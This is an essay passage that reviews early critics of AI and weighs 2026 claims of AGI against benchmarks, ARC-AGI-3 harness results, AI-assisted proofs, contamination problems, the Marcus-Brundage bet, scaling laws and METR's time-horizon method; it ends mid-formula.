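This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Because of it, a program that solves five-step problems instantly may be useless on twenty-step problems, and a computer a thousand times faster can handle only three more steps. The heuristic helps far more, but it too fails by forty steps.

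Lighthill named the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about it from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. Both were right, but the heuristics that worked well came from people who knew the particular task. For example, looking for undefended pieces speeds up a chess program but does not help a program prove theorems. The general part of the General Problem Solver was its search procedure, which was also the part subject to the explosion. Expert systems needed little search because specialists had already supplied the answers to most of the choices, which also limited each system to a narrow range of problems.

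### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel believed that in 1952 he had been the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By 1958 more than 200 people were doing so. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) explained why many of them thought a working system was near. They had quickly solved a large number of problems, but those were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

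He illustrated the mistake with a twenty-word Russian sentence. If many of its words have several English equivalents, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four. The program may still be far from finishing, even though only 3⁴, or 81, translations remain, because the last four words may require a kind of knowledge it does not have at all.

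An appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), gives Bar-Hillel's best-known example. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Grammar doesn't show which kind of pen is meant, and a dictionary doesn't list the relative sizes of things. Colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical" because people know endlessly many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

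Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of the time. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was expected soon, and the government stopped funding the work. SHRDLU could resolve ambiguities like the two meanings of "pen" only because the facts it needed about its table top were few enough to write down.

But Bar-Hillel went further, writing that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in this passage, and that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable "altogether". Current language models translate the passage correctly. He also thought his colleagues overrated statistics, and that it was wasteful to derive the rules of a language from a large body of text when good grammar books existed. Machine translation eventually succeeded by learning from text.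 However, he had allowed for this possibility, writing in the same survey that he did not believe machines would ever translate well consistently unless they could learn.

### Dreyfus on climbing trees

Dreyfus found that early success in game playing, problem solving and translation was followed by confident forecasts and then very little progress. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess-playing program and forecast that a "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to produce important mathematics and music. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved simple theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Machines were not proving such theorems in 1963.

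Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. He later called this the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first part of a continuous path to the goal, which assumes that such a path exists. A climber gets higher with every branch, but that is no evidence that trees reach the moon. Some early successes are real first steps, as Fermi's pile was. Fermi could tell because he had a measurement that applied to both small and large reactors.

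Dreyfus also had a theory of why the programs stalled. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising and only then starts to calculate, rather than examining every piece in turn. Players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus thought people did this by using information at the edge of their attention, separating the essential from the inessential, and leaving meanings vague until they need to be precise. He argued that no digital computer could do any of these things. He therefore expected computers to manage rote association and simple formal problems such as draughts, achieve only a little in complex formal ones such as chess, and fail completely at everyday activities, including the use of natural language.

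Dreyfus's prediction about chess was narrower than its reputation suggests. He conceded that a computer could in principle calculate every line of play, and that only experiment could show what faster machines and better heuristics would achieve. But he thought the limit was probably near, and that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), a computer scientist at MIT, made fun of another of Dreyfus's arguments, that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert also dismissed as muddled Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess.

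Dreyfus was wrong about chess. A program from MIT beat him in 1967, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. McCarthy, who was on the other side of the dispute, had made a similar mistake. He thought programs would probably not reach master level until programmers could give them general patterns of position, and he had bet £250 that programs would rise above amateur level by 1978. He lost the bet, and programs reached master level in the 1980s in large part because of faster search.

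Deep Blue also supported Dreyfus's argument about first steps. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early researchers had believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. Deep Blue played better chess than any person but could do nothing else.

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading the 1965 paper he concluded that its criticisms of the AI of the time were largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. That reading is too generous to parts of the paper. Dreyfus wrote in its summary that significant progress on language and chess would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and in its conclusion he called them non-digital. He also quoted with approval Claude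 Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested that a machine for recognising patterns or translating might have no single component with a simple, easily described function. Neural networks fit Shannon's description well, but they run on digital chips.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, which he based on two months of reading and correspondence. He approved of work on automating particular tasks and of computer models of the nervous system. He criticised the research between these two areas, on robots and programs meant to show general abilities. In his view, AI programs succeeded only when their designers built in a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. His report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

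Lighthill endorsed the view that it was unrealistic to expect, within the twentieth century, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. That forecast was correct, and much better than that of some scientists who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s. He also expected success to go to those who concentrated on practical problems and learned them in detail, as the builders of expert systems later did. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000, so he did not predict that general programs would never exist.

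Lighthill's judgements about particular abilities were less reliable. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, neural networks designed by LeCun and his colleagues had learned to do it from examples and were reading at least a tenth of all the cheques written in the United States. Lighthill had assumed that designers would have to supply the knowledge a program needed, and he had seen learning work only on very small problems, such as recognising the spoken names of the ten digits.

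### Names that claim too much

AI researchers also criticised their own field. McCarthy complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone programs a computer to do something new and reports that it did so, without finding out what made it possible. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and blamed this partly on its vocabulary. Programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. As Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains, the mistake is to use such a name without evidence that the part does what the word means when applied to people.

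McDermott proposed giving the part of a program that supposedly understands a name like G0034, and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 understood anything. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more accurate. Under that name, few people would have taken the program's success with the missionaries and cannibals as a sign that it would soon solve problems in general.

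McDermott's paper also mocks researchers who describe the faults of the first version of a program as though they had already written the second. This is another case of the first-step fallacy, since the second version has been described but not written. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, a programmer who reviewed the paper 33 years later, thought this still happened. McDermott didn't forecast what machines would be able to do, so later progress has not shown him to be wrong. But his argument is limited, because a badly chosen name doesn't make a program worse. G0034 might understand something, and only its performance can show whether it does.

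### What happens when the domain widens

The critics' arguments suggest testing any impressive program by widening the range of problems and seeing whether it still performs well without anyone adding new knowledge by hand. GPS, SHRDLU, R1 and Deep Blue all fail this test, because people would have needed to write new descriptions, facts or rules for every new subject, with no obvious limit to how much they would have to write.

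Programs that learn can generalise, because they get the new knowledge they need from data or practice. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later wrote that AI had two rival schools from early on, one based on problem solving and logic and the other on learning and statistics. The failures of the 1960s and 1970s came mostly from the first school. The second was slow to produce results, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It used the same learning method for all three, with a separate network for each, and its designers gave it the rules but no advice on how to play well.

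GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, widened the range of tasks much further. Given a few examples of a task, it could translate, answer general-knowledge questions, do simple arithmetic and write short programs, although nobody had written rules for any of these and its weights did not change between tasks. It showed that a machine could learn the kind of knowledge in Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia from existing text, though very imperfectly.

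GPT-3 also dealt with the combinatorial explosion differently. It chose each piece of text from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a passage of twenty pieces could take about 10⁹⁴ forms. At each step it calculated one probability for every piece in the vocabulary, about a million for the whole passage, instead of searching through the possible passages. Training had already set the weights so that sensible continuations usually received high probabilities. This amounts to a heuristic for almost any subject, learned using a great deal of computing power instead of written by specialists.

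GPT-3 did much better on the critics' test than any earlier program, but it did not pass completely. In OpenAI's own trials it got nearly every two-digit addition right, but only about 80 percent of three-digit ones and about 10 percent of five-digit ones. A child who understands how to carry digits can add numbers of any length, if slowly. Later models have largely overcome this weakness, but it shows how the test has to change for a system that learns. Designers can widen such a system's range by adding data, so critics now have to ask how well it does on problems that its data did not cover. This was easy to check with SHRDLU, since anyone could ask it about something other than blocks, but it is much harder with a model trained on a large part of the internet.

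## Today's systems measured against tests of general intelligence

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Huang has an interest in making that claim. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his post mentioned Astra's training on Nvidia chips, and TechSpot (2026) notes that he had announced AGI before.

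Neither man tied his claim to a definition or a test. So a week after the release, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, checked Astra's known results against tests of general intelligence proposed since 1950.

### Tests proposed since 1950

The oldest test in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Another test, the Lovelace test, requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. For both tests, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. The Lovelace test is also a poor fit for neural networks, because nobody understands their workings in detail and a language model therefore meets the wording of the test almost automatically.

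Other proposed tests are closer to everyday life. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures how many paid human jobs a machine could do. In the coffee test, a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. This test is often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Astra has no body, so it would need a robot to attempt this. The AGI Society found that nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed abilities, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

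Most of the evidence about Astra comes from benchmarks instead. These are some of the scores that OpenAI reported:

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems that have a checkable answer | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer by operating its ordinary programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands into a terminal | 57.9% |
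| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-written questions from many academic subjects, using software tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business workflows that involve several applications | 41.4% |

The percentages are not comparable with one another. Almost anyone would score close to zero on FrontierMath, including people who use office software all day without trouble. Still, it is striking that Astra solved nearly all the research-level mathematics but failed more than half of the business workflows, which are more like ordinary work. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several published scores after the launch.

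OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works independently and does most economically valuable jobs better than people, which is close to Nilsson's idea. The company has a benchmark for this, GDPval, made up of tasks that professionals do in their jobs. But according to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra.

### ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to a different benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which he said was now "saturated", meaning that Astra's score left almost no room for improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark therefore measures how fast a system learns something new.

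The test consists of small turn-based games with abstract graphics. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games use no language and require only basic knowledge of the world.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. People solved every game. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. This is slightly harder to match than a typical person's performance, because people who gave up on a level don't count towards its median. A system is scored on both whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

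When the foundation launched the benchmark, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to R&D World. By contrast, in its most thorough run with OpenAI's own software, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient, because it assumed that an AI that solved a game would still need far more exploration than a person.

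Astra's notes from the games also bear on LeCun's complaint that language models have no model of the world and cannot plan. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and listed its intended moves in order. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built programs for the maze game that found routes, predicted the patrols and checked those predictions against what happened. This seems to involve both modelling and planning. But the games are small and deterministic, unlike the physical world, which is LeCun's main concern.

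### The model and the software around it

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what information it keeps. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
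|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap comes from memory. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send back any information the model needs about the game so far. Astra reasons at length before it acts, in text that users do not see. The standard harness discards this reasoning and returns only the notes Astra wrote down. OpenAI's adapter returns the hidden reasoning too, and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. With the standard harness, Astra must repeatedly redo reasoning it has already done, which also explains why its best run with the adapter cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

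Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises the bottom row. With no reasoning effort, Astra did better inside OpenAI's adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin also shows that a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was misleading because Sol had used the standard harness. In that harness Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still an eightfold improvement.

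The headline goes too far, though. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter gives Astra back its own reasoning and adds nothing about the games, so the solutions still come from the model. The people in the baseline study also kept their memories between turns, so the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness because it treats all developers alike, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions, where it has to judge for itself what is worth writing down.

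Both numbers are correct, but they describe two systems that share the same weights. The claim that "the model" has reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 needs the qualifier "when software preserves its reasoning". The qualifier hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use Astra, because the product can include the software. It matters more to a forecaster, because a memory problem that engineers can fix with an adapter is a much smaller obstacle than an inability to learn. Before anyone ran the second test, a critic could easily have taken the 62.7 percent as a sign that the model couldn't learn.

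ARC Prize does not think Astra is AGI. The foundation warned when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most problems at work lack. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, told Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the benchmark measures only one part of general intelligence and that no single test is ever likely to measure all of it. He was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything, and many definitions of AGI require less.

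### New proofs as evidence

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The proof shows that such a flow can "blow up", meaning that speeds grow without limit in a finite time. According to the AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The result is therefore evidence about OpenAI's methods, but only weak evidence about Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were praising.

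A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard formula gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean.

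A proof can pass a computer check even if the theorem in the code isn't the one people care about. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, confirmed that the code proves the library's existing statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, separately written checking program found no errors.

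The Navier-Stokes proof shows why a Lean proof needs to be compared with the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof, according to a summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The computer checked the Lean version, so its check does not extend to the written argument.

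People contributed very different amounts to these results. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real one, and that Claude then moved ahead of him with ideas that astonished him. Outsiders cannot divide the credit precisely from what has been published so far. In October, by contrast, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, and Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of them came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of how much current AI can do alone, although the Riemann proof better shows how deep a problem it can help to solve.

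These results overturn some confident statements about what AI cannot do. One is that a language model can only repeat or paraphrase what people have already written, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Another comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September 2025 that AI could help an expert who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This was true at the time, and Aaronson limited his claim to "right now". About a year later, OpenAI's models were producing hundreds of complete results.

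A subtler doubt was that AI companies were solving famous problems that happened to suit their machines, and announcing only those. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's answer that a proof of the hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky added that, only a week before the proof appeared, forecasters had expected it in 2035. A success that someone named beforehand is much stronger evidence than one chosen afterwards, because the test was set before anyone knew the result.

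Yudkowsky also said he expected the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That covers a good deal of programming and engineering, and he worries that it covers AI research too. It leaves out work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was right, such as managing a team or choosing which question a laboratory should study. In mathematics, Lean can flag a failed step in a system's proof within minutes. The proofs are very strong evidence that AI can do difficult and original intellectual work, but weaker evidence that it can do most intellectual work.

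### Contaminated and faulty tests

Critics have good reasons for distrusting benchmark scores. The simplest is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the data a model was trained on. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and can truly solve a share *s* of the other problems, it will score

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

A model that can solve half of a set of problems, and has memorised the answers to 40 percent of them, scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell this model from one that can solve 70 percent of them and has memorised nothing.

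Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is mathematically impossible, also make the case against benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects on which leading models were scoring about 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The staff had also audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and concluded that 59.4 percent had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct programs.

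A test that rejects correct programs makes a model look worse than it is, so the second finding suggests that scores were too low, although people often cite it as evidence that they were too high. The 59.4 percent figure also covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones the model tended to fail. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems in the full set. If none of those 82 could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, and a model that scored well above that would probably be remembering what the faulty tests expected. By early 2026 the benchmark could no longer distinguish good models from better ones, which was a sufficient reason to drop it.

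A replacement called SWE-bench Pro includes private code that models could not have seen. Leading models at first scored about 23 percent on it, compared with more than 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of the drop occurred because the new problems were longer and harder. They also cite a review of 55 studies of contamination, which found that no detection method works reliably in all cases. Critics and developers can therefore rarely prove whether a score is contaminated.

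Even a model that has never seen a test's questions may have had too much practice on similar ones. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if 20 versions are equally good, the luckiest will score above their average.

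These criticisms affect some results much more than others. Contamination could explain a large part of a high score on any fixed set of public questions. It is a less plausible explanation for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation does not publish the games it uses for the main score. Developers could still have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, which may account for part of the jump from below 1 percent. A model trained this way has learned to explore small abstract games, which is a real skill but narrower than the ability to learn anything a person can. OpenAI tried to address the same doubt about Astra's perfect score on a computer security test, which involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. It built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months and reports large gains there too.

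Contamination cannot explain a new proof, because no answer to the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to memorise. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written another attempt, a 940-page draft, without AI, but it became public only on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Within hours, readers using AI models had found problems in the draft.

### The exchange in *Nature*

Even scores that are perfectly clean may not measure general intelligence. Two groups of academics argued about this in *Nature* in 2026.

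The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, opened the exchange with *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, written months before Astra. They answer yes, and argue that people hold machines to a standard no human meets. A person can be generally intelligent without being perfect or knowing every subject, and a machine need not think as people do. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They point out that in a 2025 version of Turing's game, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real people, and that models have won gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to prove new theorems. They answer the objection that language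 models have no bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice. They accept that models invent facts, but reply that people have false memories too. Each of these results could have its own explanation, they say, but general intelligence best explains them all together.

The reply came from the computer scientist Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Capraro and Gary Marcus. Its longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. The term used to require flexible and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, and in their view high scores on well-known tests do not show that. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, and nobody concluded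 that pigeons could reason. A system can produce the right output through the wrong process. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict, but people held back where the evidence was thin and models remained confident. Some medical models kept giving accurate answers after researchers removed information the models should have needed. On the economy, the reply cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

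The medical example is strong. If a model can answer a question about a patient without the relevant information, the test does not measure diagnosis, whatever the score. The economic argument is much weaker, because Acemoglu's figure is a forecast rather than a measurement, and companies can be slow to adopt even a highly intelligent machine.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument about processes appeals to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but that definition considers only behaviour, counting the rewards an agent earns regardless of how it earns them. The other examples also rely on behaviour. The pigeons would have failed almost any other test, and the news study exposed the models because they behaved differently when evidence was scarce. This supports using wider and less predictable tests, but not the conclusion that no amount of successful performance could show general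 intelligence.

The reply's argument about mathematics has dated quickly. Models had by then solved some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed this on the grounds that the problems may have stayed open because they were obscure, and that the models had mostly searched and recombined known techniques. Obscurity cannot explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open. The objection about recombination might still apply, since mathematicians who looked at the proof say that it draws on much of the number theory of the last fifty years. But if recombining known techniques can settle the most famous problem in mathematics, a machine that can only recombine is less limited than the objection implies.

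Chen and colleagues' argument has a different weakness. Their list of varied successes is good evidence of breadth, but the items were chosen because the models had succeeded at them. The same models failed at other things any office worker does, such as learning a job over several months, and those failures also need explaining.

### Moving the goalposts

Advocates often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research company Forrester, makes this complaint about Marcus. In reply to Huang's post, Marcus said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and he referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made. Forrester objects that Marcus had helped write a different definition of AGI and was now using a harder one instead.

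The dates do not support that version of events. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on the ten tasks at the end of 2024, long before Astra and also before the definition that Forrester prefers. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In shortened form, they are:

1. Follow a new film, and explain its plot and characters without inventing anything.
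2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
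9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew, in comments quoted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and several of the tasks look closer than his count suggests. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear directly on the fourth, although "almost any" video game includes many that are faster and more complicated than the ones in that test. The Navier-Stokes proof is an attempt at the tenth, but its Lean version did not match the written argument, which is the kind of error the task is meant to rule out. The Riemann proof might be important enough for the ninth, but it had months of guidance from Alpöge, and the task allows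 little or no help.

Forrester is right that tasks seven to nine are beyond ordinary human ability. Brundage needs eight successes and the list has only seven other tasks, so he cannot win unless an AI does something worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. He would lose the bet with a system that could do everything an ordinary office worker does. Passing would be very strong evidence of general intelligence, but a score of seven would be weak evidence against it.

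Advocates have also changed the criteria for general intelligence in ways that favor their case. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that people in the field once expected AGI to handle physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car, and that most narrowed the definition as robotics fell behind.

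Changing a test is sometimes reasonable. Chess stopped being a useful test of general intelligence after Deep Blue. The change is suspicious only if the critic cannot say what the old test failed to measure, or will not name a new one before the next machine arrives. Marcus has done better by that standard than Brockman and Huang, because he has committed to a list that could prove him wrong. AI has just over a year left to do so.

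## Extrapolating trends: scaling laws and task length

Brundage's bet with Marcus runs to the end of 2027. To estimate how much better AI will be by then, a forecaster needs a rate of improvement as well as a score from 2026. People who predict when AGI will arrive have often relied on the fall in language models' error as developers use more computing power, or on the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

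### What scaling laws predict

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model did not train on.

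In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the average loss fell along a smooth curve. When they divided the computing power well between model size and data, the curve was close to

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. Another tenfold increase cuts 11 percent of what is left. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power.

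On this formula the loss could eventually fall almost to zero, which can't be right, because nobody could always guess the next word. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, so scaling can reduce only the other two terms. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for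 Gopher, and Chinchilla also did better on most benchmarks.

Suppose a developer used ten times Chinchilla's computing power and divided the increase equally between model size and training data. Under Hoffmann's formula, the reducible part of the loss would fall by about 29 percent, but the total loss would fall by only about 4 percent. Under Kaplan's formula, the total loss would fall by 11 percent. Each formula fits the models used to derive it, but the two give different results beyond that range.

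Sarma and colleagues nevertheless count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that have real predictive value, and developers use them to plan large training runs. But scaling laws predict a model's loss, not the abilities that people asking about AGI want to know about.

The loss is an average over tokens, and an ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation. If a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 5 percent to near certainty, its loss on those tokens falls by about 3, but its average loss falls by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice on a graph. Learning obscure facts, such as the names of minor footballers, could lower the average much more.

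Abilities that take several steps can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit, that rises to about 35 percent, and at 99 percent per digit, to about 90 percent. The improvement looks sudden to someone who scores only complete answers. Scoring each digit shows steady progress, but predicting that progress from the loss still requires knowing in advance how per-digit accuracy depends on it.

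These formulas also cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of ability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, a speedup that neither formula could have predicted.

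### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the problem by measuring what models can do. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR works out how long each task takes a human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. If there is no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time. The AI system tries each task several times, and a program usually checks whether each attempt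 succeeded.

METR next fits a curve to the results. In a slightly simplified form, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

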